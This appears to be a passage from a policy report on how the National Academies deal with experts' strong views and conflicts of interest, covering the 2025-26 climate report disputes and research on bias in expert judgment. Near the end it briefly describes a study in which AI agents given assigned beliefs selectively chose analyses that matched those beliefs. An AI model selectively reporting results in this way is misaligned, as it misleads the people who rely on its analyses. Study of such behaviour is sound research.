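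## How do the National Academies appoint people with strong views?

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine let people with strong published views serve on their committees if they are willing to change their minds, and try to include members who disagree. The Academies have put this rule in writing, which the FDA has never done for intellectual bias. Since 2025, the Academies' reports on climate change have tested the rule, and congressional Republicans and President Trump have accused the Academies of bias.

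### Why the government relies on the Academies

The Academies are a private, nonprofit organisation. Congress chartered the oldest part, the National Academy of Sciences, in 1863, and academies of engineering and medicine joined it later. The charter requires the organisation to "investigate, examine, experiment, and report on any subject of science or art" when the government asks. Volunteer committees write the reports, and federal money pays for most of the work. Congress and agencies often turn to the Academies on contentious subjects because most committee members don't work for the agency that has to act on the report.

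The National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003) explains the legal terms of this arrangement, which Congress added to FACA in 1997. When the Academies set up a committee under an agreement with an agency, the agency may use its advice only if no federal official managed or controlled the committee. The Academies must also publish the nominees' names and short biographies and invite comments. They must make their "best efforts" to keep out conflicts of interest and to achieve a fair balance "as determined by the Academy." Under that wording, a judge probably has less room to second-guess the Academies than Judge Murphy had with the vaccine committee.

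### What the 2025 policy allows

The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees*, revised in January 2025, contains the current rules. They apply to committees that produce findings, conclusions or recommendations, but not to workshops or roundtables.

A financial conflict bars a person from appointment. This applies if the committee's work could directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, partner or dependent child. Current ties to an organisation with such a stake also count, including a job, a directorship, paid consulting, and paid or unpaid work as an expert witness. The policy exempts assets worth less than $15,000, diversified funds, and research grants awarded on merit and without restrictions.

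The Academies can appoint a person with a conflict only if the conflict is *unavoidable*, meaning they could not find an available person with the expertise and no conflict. They must announce the conflict when they form the committee, post it on their website and record it in the report. The FDA's waiver test, which weighs need against conflict, is looser.

Under the National Academies' policy, a candidate may have "strongly held views or biases," or close ties to a group that has taken a strong position, and still serve "as long as the individual remains open to new learning" that could change those views. The Academies may then have to add members with contrasting views. They cannot appoint someone who is closed to any new learning or discussion that could change their mind.

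Members also have to disclose two kinds of information about their leanings, which the Academies publish when they form the committee and again in its report:

- any tie within the past five years, such as a job, board seat or consultancy, to an organisation that has taken a public position on an issue central to the committee's work
- anything the member has published or said publicly in the past five years that takes a position on such an issue

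For example, a member of a study on weather forecasting would have to disclose having served on the board of a nonprofit that called for more spending on weather satellites. Members must also disclose any other fact that could significantly affect how the public sees the committee's objectivity. The policy's example is a member of a fuel economy committee whose adult daughter is vice president for engineering at a car company.

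Under these rules, Deborah Rice's testimony for a ban on deca-BDE would have appeared beside her name from the start, and the Academies might have added a toxicologist who opposed the ban. Sidney Wolfe would have disclosed his newsletter's advice against taking Yaz and probably kept his vote.

### How the rules changed after 2003

The Academies have distinguished bias from conflict of interest since at least 2003. Their policy from that year treated a fixed public position as a potential source of bias, which staff should normally offset with other members, but it drew the lines between bias and conflict of interest differently from the current policy.

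| Issue | 2003 policy | 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a conflict | "Any financial or other interest" that could significantly impair objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage | Financial interests, and current ties to organisations that have them |
| Whose views bar them | People who are totally committed to a view and unwilling, or "reasonably perceived to be unwilling," to consider contrary evidence | People who are not open to any learning that could change their views |
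| Leading a group with a fixed position | May be a conflict | Members must disclose it, but it is a conflict only if the group has a financial stake |
| What the public learns about members | Names, short biographies and unavoidable conflicts | Also past ties and public statements from the previous five years |

The 2003 wording on perception resembled the *Cinderella* test and the 1992 definition of intellectual bias, which both cover people who only appear to have made up their minds. The 2025 clause depends only on whether the person is actually open-minded, which protects outspoken experts from being excluded because of their reputations. The Academies now address perceptions mainly through disclosure.

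Much of the change dates from September 2021, when the Academies adopted a new policy after a damaging controversy over one of their committees. That February, the committee had advised Congress not to make drug companies refund the cost of medicine wasted because the companies sold it in oversized vials. POGO, the watchdog group that had challenged the Yaz vote, found that at least seven of the committee's 14 members had current or past ties to drug companies that the report did not mention. Two more had conflicts that the Academies had declared unavoidable. One member was earning $875 an hour as an expert witness for Merck while he served. The 2003 policy had already listed expert witness work as an interest deserving particular attention, so the failure may have been in how the Academies applied it.

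POGO thought the 2021 policy was too weak and sent the Academies 11 recommendations that December. It wanted them to abolish the $15,000 threshold, close the exemption for merit-based research grants, and disqualify anyone with a financial tie in the previous ten years, with publicly explained exceptions. It also asked them to disclose every relevant past statement, however old, with a link or summary, arguing that people may be motivated to defend positions they have already taken. The 2025 text keeps the threshold, the exemption and the five-year limits.

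POGO was right that five years is an arbitrary limit. An expert who campaigned for a chemical ban six years ago and has been silent since may be as committed as one who testified last spring. But a ten-year bar on financial ties would further shrink the pool of experts in fields where industry pays for much of the research. Even POGO did not ask the Academies to exclude anyone for an opinion.

### Telling an open mind from a closed one

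The policy does not explain how staff should decide whether a candidate is open to new learning. Taken literally, the clause is as lenient as the courts' "unalterably closed mind" test for rulemaking, because it excludes only people whom no evidence could persuade. Few scientists would describe themselves that way, so asking candidates directly would probably exclude almost nobody.

Staff could more usefully ask a candidate to name a result that would change her mind, then check whether a study could plausibly produce it. They could also look for published conclusions she has revised, or ask people who served with her on other panels. These checks can mislead too. Someone who has never changed her position may have been right all along, and a well-prepared candidate can name a result that she would dismiss if it appeared.

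The Academies publish the names of proposed committee members and give the public 20 days to comment. POGO complained that the announcements usually contained only cursory biographies, which left the public little to comment on. The 2025 policy requires disclosure "at the time of committee formation," which helps commenters only if the Academies publish the information before the comment period ends.

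Staff can't reliably observe whether a candidate is open to contrary evidence, so the Academies have to rely mostly on balancing the views on a committee. A member who resists contrary evidence does less harm if a colleague insists that the committee consider it. But that works only if the Academies can find a qualified colleague who disagrees.

### When nearly all specialists agree

In some fields, the Academies can find very few specialists who dissent from the majority view. Suppose 95% of the specialists on a question agree and the Academies need a committee of 15. If staff ignored opinions when choosing members, about 46% of committees (0.95^15) would have no dissenters, and would look one-sided to a dissenter despite being chosen fairly. If staff instead sought out three dissenters, they would make up 20% of the committee, four times their share of the field.

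Under the policy, a committee should have "an appropriate range of perspectives," and its membership should reflect the balance both of the expert communities and of the communities with a stake in the outcome. These two kinds of balance can conflict. On climate change, for example, oil companies and the cities suing them are sharply divided over who should pay for damage, while climate scientists largely agree that human emissions are warming the planet.

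One way to balance a committee is to appoint people who disagree about the question it has to answer. Scientists who agree about warming still differ over how confidently anyone can link it to a particular storm, so a committee on storms can include that range of views without seating someone who rejects the basic physics. This will not satisfy critics who think the broad agreement is a product of bias, and they may argue that a field can drive out its dissenters. Nobody can rule that out just by counting how many scientists agree, but the same argument would justify seating dissenters on any settled question.

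### The review of greenhouse gases

In August 2025, the Academies announced a fast review of the evidence on greenhouse gases gathered since 2009 and paid for it with their own money. The EPA had recently proposed to repeal its 2009 finding on greenhouse gases, relying on the Energy Department group's report. Shirley Tilghman, a molecular biologist and former president of Princeton University, chaired the review committee. In September, the committee concluded that the EPA's finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger.

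That month James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, opened an inquiry. He questioned the motives behind the study and the impartiality of its members, and asked the Academies for documents. His concern about motive had some basis, since the Academies had started the study without a request from the EPA and timed it to inform the agency's decision. The study's defenders could reply that the Academies exist to answer scientific questions like the effect of greenhouse gases, and that evidence is most useful before an agency decides.

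No agency had commissioned the review, so FACA's special terms for the Academies do not seem to have applied to it. The Academies' own policy required balance and left them to judge whether they had achieved it. The Energy Department's group had been one-sided, but critics of the Academies could fairly ask who on Tilghman's committee would argue the opposing case.

### The study of individual disasters

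A second committee examined *extreme event attribution*, a narrower topic that mattered more in court. This is research into how far climate change has made a particular heat wave, flood or storm more likely or more severe. Researchers estimate the chance of such an event in today's climate and compare it with the chance in a simulated world without human emissions. If a heat wave has a 4% chance of happening each year now and would have had a 1% chance without those emissions, it has become four times as likely. By a common measure, human influence then accounts for 75% of today's risk (1 − 0.01/0.04).

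Cities and states have filed about two dozen lawsuits that seek compensation from fossil fuel companies, and this research could help them. To win, they would also have to connect the damage to particular companies, which is a harder scientific and legal problem.

Hiar, Clark and Harvey (2026), in *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report*, described the pressure on the Academies' 15-person committee before it published anything. Argus Insight, an opposition research firm that aides from Trump's first term helped found, sent at least nine records requests to public universities where members worked. It asked for members' internal communications and any emails with people outside the committee. Two people left the committee, which the reporters attributed to the scrutiny.

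In April 2026 the Republican leaders of the House Science Committee asked the Academies about the work of their study committee, citing "the appearance of impropriety and member bias." The Academies said they were following their usual process, including peer review. They released the report on 16 July. The same day, the House committee complained that the Academies had not been forthcoming enough and threatened to use its oversight powers to get the rest of the information. Harvey and Hiar (2026), in *National Academies finds growing evidence linking climate change to disasters*, expected the report to be one of the Academies' most closely scrutinised publications in years.

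POLITICO's *New climate report adds fuel to billion-dollar legal fight* (2026) reports that an oil industry group saw the "fingerprints" of litigation activists and plaintiffs' lawyers all over the committee's report. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, had accused the Academies of "stealth advocacy in support of climate litigation" on the day of the committee's first meeting. The committee's chair, the atmospheric scientist Jim Hurrell, said that members had kept to their assigned task and ignored the criticism. He also said that the field grew out of an effort to understand climate change and its effects, and denied that scientists had invented it for use in lawsuits.

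The critics' most specific evidence concerns people who were not on the committee. Catenacci (2026) reported in *High-Profile Report Linking Extreme Weather to Human-Caused Climate Change Lists Lawyer*, an article for the conservative Washington Free Beacon, that the report's acknowledgments named a lawyer and several researchers with ties to the lawsuits. A committee can thank people for information without adopting their conclusions, and a committee studying a contested subject should probably hear from both sides. The acknowledgments would be better evidence of bias if the committee had heard only from the plaintiffs' side or had let outsiders shape its text.

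The report gave the plaintiffs less than either side's rhetoric suggested. According to POLITICO, it dealt mainly with technical methods and made no recommendations about how courts should use them. Its value to the plaintiffs came from the Academies' reputation. Patrick Parenteau, an emeritus law professor who has given free advice to a law firm that works on climate cases, said that a judge is more likely to let a jury hear evidence that the Academies have endorsed, because people regard them as unbiased. That reputation gives the companies' allies a reason to attack the Academies' neutrality whether or not the committee was biased, and it gives the Academies a reason to be especially careful about whom they consult.

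### The judges' manual

The charge of hidden influence was stronger in the case of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which helps judges handle technical testimony. The Academies produce it with the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research and education agency. The fourth edition came out on 31 December 2025 and was the first with a chapter on climate science. Jessica Wentz, a senior fellow at Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, and Radley Horton, a climate professor at Columbia, wrote the chapter.

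In late January 2026, Republican attorneys general from 27 states complained that the chapter would predispose judges towards the plaintiffs in climate cases. The center withdrew it on 6 February, but the Academies left it on their website. Wentz and Horton defended the chapter, saying that outside scientists and judges had reviewed it extensively and held it to the same standards as the rest of the manual (quoted in Mogensen, *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge's manual*). Democratic attorneys general and members of Congress asked the center to restore it, arguing that partisan officials should have no say in what counts as reliable scientific information.

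#### The charge of undisclosed authorship

The dispute then turned to Michael Burger, the Sabin Center's executive director. He is also counsel at Sher Edling, a law firm that represents many of the governments suing oil companies. In a letter to Burger on 28 April, the House Judiciary Committee (2026) cited an analysis that found substantial similarities between the chapter and a 2020 law journal article about climate attribution. The committee wrote that if the analysis was accurate, Burger might have been "in effect, an undisclosed third author."

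The similarities are weak evidence for that. Burger had written the 2020 article with Wentz and Horton, who could have been reusing their own words in the chapter. They also thanked Burger there, among others, for "insights and helpful feedback," so readers could see he had been involved.

*"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies* (2026), a post on Pielke's blog, quotes at length from emails that the House committee's Republican staff released on 30 September. In December 2022 an adviser to the Academies invited Burger to write the chapter and suggested that he draw on the 2020 article. Burger proposed Wentz and Horton as co-authors and disclosed that he represented governments in climate suits. In March 2023 an official of the Federal Judicial Center told all three that the committee of judges and scientists overseeing the manual thought it "inadvisable for Mike to author it." She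 thanked Burger for his candour and asked Wentz and Horton to continue. According to Pielke, Burger agreed to step aside but kept helping to draft and edit the chapter, in Burger's words "behind the scenes."

The Republican staff and Pielke are critics who chose which emails to highlight, so the fuller correspondence could make Burger's contribution look smaller. It also counts in his favour that he raised the conflict himself. But the overseers had excluded him as an author because his role might affect how people saw the chapter's objectivity. If he then helped to draft it, a line thanking him for feedback did not tell readers enough about his involvement.

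The case against Wentz and Horton is different because a scholar can in principle abandon a published view on attribution, while a lawyer owes a duty to his clients. Pielke argues that they had many of the same conflicts as Burger, and Republicans said that the pair had praised litigation as a political tool, which Wentz and Horton dispute. Under the Academies' policy for committee members, Burger's work would probably have been a disqualifying conflict because he represented clients with a financial stake in the subject. Wentz and Horton would have had to disclose their article, and the Academies might have needed a contributor with a contrasting view.

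However, the policy covers committee members and does not mention outside authors whom a committee recruits. In a message to Wentz and Horton, the overseers warned that the chapter should reflect how difficult it is to attribute climate damage to specific sources, and that "bias toward various legal positions might inadvertently surface." But they left the chapter with these two authors, who had already written on the subject together, so any contrasting view had to come from reviewers. House Republicans later complained that scientists with differing views had not independently reviewed the chapter. The authors replied that scientists and judges had reviewed it, but this does not fully answer the complaint, because those reviewers may all have agreed with them.

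#### The funding threat and the August decision

Political pressure on the Academies had grown throughout the spring. Clark (2026), in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*, reports that a group of Republican attorneys general asked the administration in March to revoke federal grants to both the Academies and the Federal Judicial Center. In May, House Republicans asked the White House budget director to investigate whether to suspend or *debar* the Academies, which would cut them off from federal funding. In July, Trump called the chapter "biased" and "fraudulent" on social media and said he was ordering contract and grant officials to look at the Academies' funding.

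On 7 August the Academies took the chapter off their website and announced an independent review of the procedures they had used to produce it. They said the review would not reconsider the validity of climate science. They did not name the reviewers or announce any change to their appointments policy.

The Academies had declined to remove the chapter in February, and acted only weeks after the president threatened their funding. That timing makes it hard to believe the threat had no influence, although they attributed the decision to questions about process. The emails that came out in September show that those questions deserved an answer, but starting a review under threat can still damage an institution's credibility.

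The Academies' rules restrict the appointment of a sponsor's employees, and FACA forbids agencies to control a committee while it works, but neither stops a president from threatening the Academies' funding after they publish something he dislikes. If the Academies withdraw a chapter under such a threat, readers may reasonably wonder whether future committees will avoid conclusions that could provoke another.

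The Academies expected to finish the review by the fall, but no result had been reported by early December 2026. Congressional Republicans had meanwhile widened their case. House Judiciary Committee Republicans' *A Climate of Bias* (2026) announced a hearing for 19 November on environmental groups' efforts to influence judges. It listed two witnesses: John McCuskey, the West Virginia attorney general who had signed the January complaint, and a research director from the University of Texas's Civitas Institute. Neither Burger nor the chapter's authors were listed.

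## Do strong prior views distort technical judgment?

The FDA, the EPA and the National Academies all have rules based on the assumption that an expert's earlier views can distort her judgment. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1970s, usually by showing the same evidence to people who disagree. Other researchers have compared the results of scientists who favour rival theories. Both groups have found distortion often enough to justify some worry, but few studied people who do the work of a government evaluator. Unbiased people could also have produced some of the best-known results.

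### Reading other people's studies

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports a classic experiment with 48 undergraduates, half of whom supported capital punishment and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two studies, both invented for the experiment, of whether executions deter murder. One found a deterrent effect and the other did not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighbouring states with different laws. The psychologists varied which method came with which result. Whatever the method, students tended to rate the study that agreed with them as better done and more convincing. Students on both sides also said that the reading had strengthened their original view.

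Psychologists call the lopsided ratings *biased assimilation* and the growing gap between the two sides *polarization*. Biased assimilation has held up better in later studies. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found ample evidence of it in four studies. They found polarization on capital punishment when they asked people how far their opinions had moved, as Lord and colleagues had done, but not when they measured opinions before and after the reading. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 follow-up, concluded that genuine polarization occurs but is infrequent. In three large survey experiments, Guess and Coppock (2020) found no sign that people moved away from evidence that contradicted their views.

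Edwards and Smith (1996) examined why people rate arguments that fit their beliefs as stronger. Participants spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs and raised more objections to them, and they accepted arguments they agreed with after little checking. The objections may all have been sound, but the ratings were still biased because participants looked for faults mainly in the arguments they disagreed with.

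Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences and then surveyed working scientists on both sides of the dispute over parapsychology, the study of claims such as telepathy. Both the students and the scientists judged research reports to be of higher quality when the reports agreed with what they already believed. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, had 94 people predict a study's outcome before they read about it. Those who predicted correctly rated the study's methods more highly and its results as more important and interesting.

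### When marking down an unwelcome study makes sense

A low rating for an unwelcome study isn't always a mistake. Suppose again that a reviewer is 80% sure a drug is unsafe. She receives a new study that she thinks is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Suppose also that a sound study gives the right answer 90% of the time and a flawed one 50% of the time.

Someone who already believes a drug is probably unsafe reads a study that she thinks has a 50% chance of being sound. By Bayes' rule, she should raise that chance to about 60% if the study reports that the drug is unsafe, and lower it to about 34% if it reports that the drug is safe. She has no stake in the answer and has made no error, but she rates the study that agrees with her as more trustworthy, as the scientists in Koehler's study did. Koehler analyzed his results with Bayesian methods and concluded that this pattern might be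 defensible.

Unlike a biased reader, she should still cut her estimate that the drug is unsafe from 80% to about 63%, even after marking the unwelcome study down. The later experiments match this pattern, in which people grade evidence by how well it fits their views but still move towards it, better than they match the 1979 result.

Polarization is harder to excuse, because in this simple example two equally good studies with opposite results cancel out and leave her at 80%. In *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue that unbiased people can still move apart if they bring different background knowledge to the same evidence. Someone with good reason to distrust comparisons between neighbouring states, for instance, will learn little from a study that relies on one. So polarization doesn't prove bias either, although one-sided fault-finding remains a simpler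 explanation when the people who polarize are students with no special knowledge of criminology.

Experiments on peer review leave less room for explanations other than bias, because reviewers can read the full design. A surprising result can suggest hidden faults, but it doesn't make that design worse. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two such experiments. Abramowitz and colleagues sent psychologists one of two manuscripts about student activists who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts differed only in whether the activists had higher or lower well-being than other students, and left-leaning psychologists ranked the manuscript significantly higher when the activists did better. Finseraas and colleagues asked Norwegian researchers to evaluate a made-up study of relations between majority and minority groups, varying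 only the conclusion. The researchers rated the same design as better when the conclusion had left-liberal implications.

### Producing evidence

Experts who run studies have more ways to influence the answer than those who read them. Researchers have measured this influence most thoroughly in psychotherapy, where an investigator who developed or practises one treatment often runs the trial that compares it with a rival. Studies tend to favour the theory or treatment their authors already preferred, a pattern called the *allegiance effect*.

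Luborsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, examined 29 studies that compared two treatments. They judged each investigator's allegiance from the published article, colleagues' ratings and the investigator's own rating. Together, these measures had a correlation of 0.85 with which treatment came out ahead. A correlation this high would account for about 70% of the variation in results.

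Later work gave a much smaller figure. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) pooled 30 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many trials. The average correlation between allegiance and outcome was 0.26, or about 7% of the variation. The correlation's size depended on whether the meta-analysts themselves favoured the idea that allegiance biases results, so people who study this bias are apparently subject to it too.

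The correlation between researchers' allegiance and trial results could arise without bias, because a therapist who has watched a treatment succeed will come to prefer it, and a fair trial will then confirm that preference. Munder and colleagues tested this explanation in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* (2012) by comparing treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder that are thought to work about equally well. If allegiance only reflected knowledge of what works, it should not have predicted which treatment did better, but they reported that it did. The test depends on the assumption that the treatments are equally effective, but it makes it unlikely that knowledge explains the whole effect.

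An investigator can produce an allegiance effect without cheating. She may have experts deliver her own therapy and assign the rival therapy to therapists who only recently learned it, or choose an outcome measure that matches what her therapy targets. Each choice can look reasonable in the published report.

Commitment to a cause or theory can also distort how people produce or read evidence, a problem called *advocacy bias*. Cope and Allison (2010) used the term *white hat bias* for one form of it, distortion in the service of ends that seem righteous. They looked at how later papers cited two trials that had tried to reduce children's and teenagers' consumption of sugary drinks. The trials had equivocal effects on weight, but fewer than a third of the citing papers described the overall findings accurately, and most of the rest exaggerated the evidence that drinking less soda prevents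 weight gain.

Comparing a trial with its citations is a good method because anyone can repeat it. But Cope and Allison examined only two trials, which they chose themselves, and they also judged the citations. Allison had taken money from food and drink companies, which have an interest in showing that their critics exaggerate. The pattern might therefore reflect his interests, those of the researchers who cited the trials, or ordinary careless citation, which tends to make findings sound stronger than they were.

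### The same data, many analysts

Studies of allegiance can't fully separate the effect of an investigator's beliefs from the effect of the trial she chose to run. Another approach is to give many researchers the same data and question and check whether their beliefs predict their answers.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to nearly three times the odds (2.93), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant increase in the odds, and nine did not.

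Before the teams saw the data, their leaders rated how likely they thought the effect was. These ratings correlated only weakly (0.14) with the teams' final estimates. By the end of the project, the correlation between beliefs and estimates was 0.41, because the leaders had changed their minds. Silberzahn and colleagues concluded that the analysts had mostly updated their beliefs rationally, rather than finding what they expected.

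That conclusion is encouraging, but the evidence for it is limited. With only 29 teams, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.14 figure runs from −0.25 to 0.49, so the experiment can't rule out a bias as large as the 0.26 that Munder and colleagues estimated for therapy researchers. The analysts also knew that other teams would see their work, and they had little need for a striking result.

#### The immigration experiment

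In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 71 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as pensions and health care. Using the same international surveys, the teams produced 1,253 estimates, from strongly negative to strongly positive. The researchers' characteristics, including their views on immigration, explained at most 1.2% of the variation, and 95.2% remained unexplained. Some of the spread arose for reasons other than bias. Engzell (2023) pointed out in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the teams were testing several hypotheses, since they could combine different measures of immigration with support for six kinds of programme.

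In January 2026 Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the results and came to a different conclusion. They sorted the teams by whether their members had said, before any analysis, that immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Thirty-one teams counted as pro-immigration and nine as anti-immigration. After adjustment for the teams' academic disciplines, skills and size, pro-immigration teams' estimates were higher by 0.085 on average (standard error 0.031), which is about the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all the estimates.

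They traced most of the gap to the design of the analyses. Teams had to decide, among other things:

- whether to merge the survey questions on different programmes into one score
- whether to measure immigration as the foreign-born share of the population or as yearly arrivals
- which countries and survey years to include

No single decision accounted for much of the gap, but combinations of five decisions accounted for 68% of it. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive.

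This also explains how one researcher could co-author two papers that disagree. The 2022 analysis estimated the effect of ideology while holding the teams' methods constant. If ideology works by leading people to choose certain methods, that calculation removes the effect the analysis was meant to measure. Similarly, comparing a drug reviewer only with colleagues who read every trial exactly as she did would not show whether her opinion of the drug affected her vote by changing how she read the trials.

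However, the new result may not hold. Without the adjustments, the average estimates were close together, at 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) argue in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* that the effect depends on how Borjas and Breznau coded the teams' disciplines. Four teams were each alone in their category, so adjusting for discipline completely absorbed their results. Their 80 estimates, which went against the hypothesis, therefore had no influence on the estimated effect. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post on the dispute, they tried 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect in only three, all close to the original.

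Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that they made a coding error and see no reason to correct their conclusions. They had run 883 versions of their own and found an effect in 88%, though with a looser significance threshold. They had acknowledged in the original article that the experiment was not designed to test for ideology, and that nine anti-immigration teams were too few to measure that group's effect well.

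The critics are more convincing here. The effect hardly appears in the raw data and depends on how one classifies four teams, so it is only a lead worth following up. It is also unclear which answer a supporter of immigration should want. One commenter on the blog post noted that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they expect it to weaken support for welfare. The dispute is a small example of the problem, since two pairs of competent analysts used the same data and reached opposite answers.

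Borjas and Breznau could not see which analyses the teams had tried and dropped. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem by using AI agents as the analysts. The experimenters assigned beliefs to the agents, which explored the data and then tended to choose final analyses that matched those beliefs. Because the experimenters assigned the beliefs, knowledge of the subject can't explain the pattern. But an agent told to hold a belief may be playing the part, so the experiment is better evidence that selective reporting can happen than of how often people do it.

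### Being hired by one side

Forensic experts are an example of evaluators whose bias can come from their role, without any earlier opinion about the case. This bias is difficult to study in real trials because lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them. The psychologist Daniel Murrie therefore set up a fake assignment, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains.

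Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders on two standard risk assessment instruments. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. All scored the same four case files, according to Big Think. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time.

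This experiment is the cleanest evidence in the field that an expert's situation can distort a technical judgment. The experts were experienced professionals who reviewed identical files, and the experimenters assigned them to sides. Both sides paid, so money alone can't explain the direction of the gap, though hope of further work from the same side might. But the experiment didn't test prior views, so it applies most directly to advisers who hold a post in an advocacy group or consult for a company, and less to someone like Sanjay Kaul, who had reached a conclusion about prasugrel on his own.

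Murrie's study also gives a reason to doubt experts who say they are unbiased. Murrie and his colleague Marcus Boccaccini later sent participants their scores so they could compare themselves with the others, and Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the participants still did not think they were biased. Randy Otto, another forensic psychologist, described experts' general attitude as "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me." The FDA and the National Academies both rely on members' own answers when screening them. People can report their shares and publications accurately, but they are probably poor judges of whether those things affect their judgment.

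### How the effect of money compares

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review of drug and device studies, is the usual benchmark for the effect of financial interests. Studies sponsored by a manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on effectiveness, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. The sponsored studies did no worse on standard quality checks, such as random assignment of patients, so the advantage may come from choices those checks don't cover, such as giving the comparison drug at too low a dose. Such choices look much like the ways therapy researchers can favour their own treatments. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, argues that intellectual interests are not conflicts of interest, but the review's figures come from dozens of papers by other people.

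For government advisers, the best evidence is Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), which covers 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial tie was to the company that made the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it, compared with members who had no ties. If half of the members without ties voted yes, about 60% of members with this kind of tie would. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not vote significantly differently from those with no ties.

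These studies report results on different scales, and only some of them can be compared fairly. The table separates the two kinds of measure and omits the immigration experiment because its result is disputed. It also includes the 2020 review of guideline panels.

| Possible source of distortion | People studied | Correlation with the outcome | Chance of a favourable outcome, relative to others |
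|---|---|---|---|
| Allegiance to a therapy | Therapy researchers | 0.26 | |
| Belief before seeing the data | 29 teams of analysts | 0.14 (−0.25 to 0.49) | |
| Being hired by one side | 108 forensic experts | Up to about 0.39 | |
| Industry sponsorship | Drug and device researchers | | 1.27 for results, 1.34 for conclusions |
| Conflicts of interest | Guideline panels | | 1.26 (0.93 to 1.69) |
| Tie to the drug's maker alone | FDA advisers | | About 1.2, if half of the others vote yes |

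The estimates for financial interests are similar, at roughly a fifth to a third more favourable outcomes. The correlations suggest that allegiance and being hired by one side can have worrying effects. However, the forensic figure is the largest gap Murrie and colleagues found, while the therapy figure is an average. Nobody has measured both kinds of interest in the same group of experts on the same scale, so these studies can't show whether opinions or money distort judgment more.

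### From researchers to government panels

None of the experiments on prior views tested a government panel. For its 2026 report, GAO searched 20 years of research and reviewed 16 articles on conflicts of interest among participants in FDA committees. The articles it described covered topics such as waivers, appearance authorizations, and payments to public speakers. None of these tested whether an adviser's published opinion predicted her vote. The FDA had no such evidence when it removed Curt Furberg, Kaul and Sidney Wolfe, and their defenders had no evidence that outspoken advisers vote fairly.

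Findings about researchers may not carry over to evaluators, whose job is different. A therapy researcher designs the trial and recruits the patients, while an FDA adviser reads a finished trial whose main outcome the company usually had to specify in advance. The adviser has fewer chances to bias the evidence, though she can still interpret it in a biased way. The studies of allegiance apply better to agency staff who analyse data themselves, or who choose which study to base a chemical's safe dose on.

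Nearly all the subjects also worked alone or in small teams, while advisers argue with one another before they vote. Silberzahn and colleagues' study offers a hint of what discussion can do. When their teams compared results, one team leader noticed that some analyses had perhaps found no effect because they adjusted for each player's club and league. Players often move, but the records gave their club and league for only one date. The organisers asked the ten teams that had made this adjustment to rerun their models without it. After the discussion, the leaders' beliefs were much closer together, with the standard deviation falling from 1.20 to 0.70 on a five-point scale.

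The teams' agreement doesn't show that they were accurate, however, because there was no known right answer to check against. A confident member can pull a group towards a mistake as well as away from one. Judges in the *Cinderella* case had this in mind when they refused to treat one commissioner's influence as harmless. Discussion probably reduces individual distortions when members disagree at the start, because someone then has a motive to look for faults the others would miss. In a group that already agrees, discussion may only make people more certain.

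### Where distortion is largest

Distortion grows with the strength of the belief. Koehler found that graduate students with stronger beliefs were more inclined to favour reports that agreed with those beliefs, and Miller and colleagues generally found more polarization among people with extreme attitudes. An agency that excludes everyone with an opinion would therefore lose many people whose judgment is only slightly distorted.

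The kind of question also matters. Koehler's scientists differed more over general verdicts, such as whether a report's methods were good, than over specific points, such as whether the researchers had properly randomised the subjects. Similarly, Murrie and colleagues found a wider gap between prosecution and defence experts on a psychopathy checklist, on which the scorer judges traits such as a lack of remorse, than on an instrument mostly based on facts such as age and past convictions.

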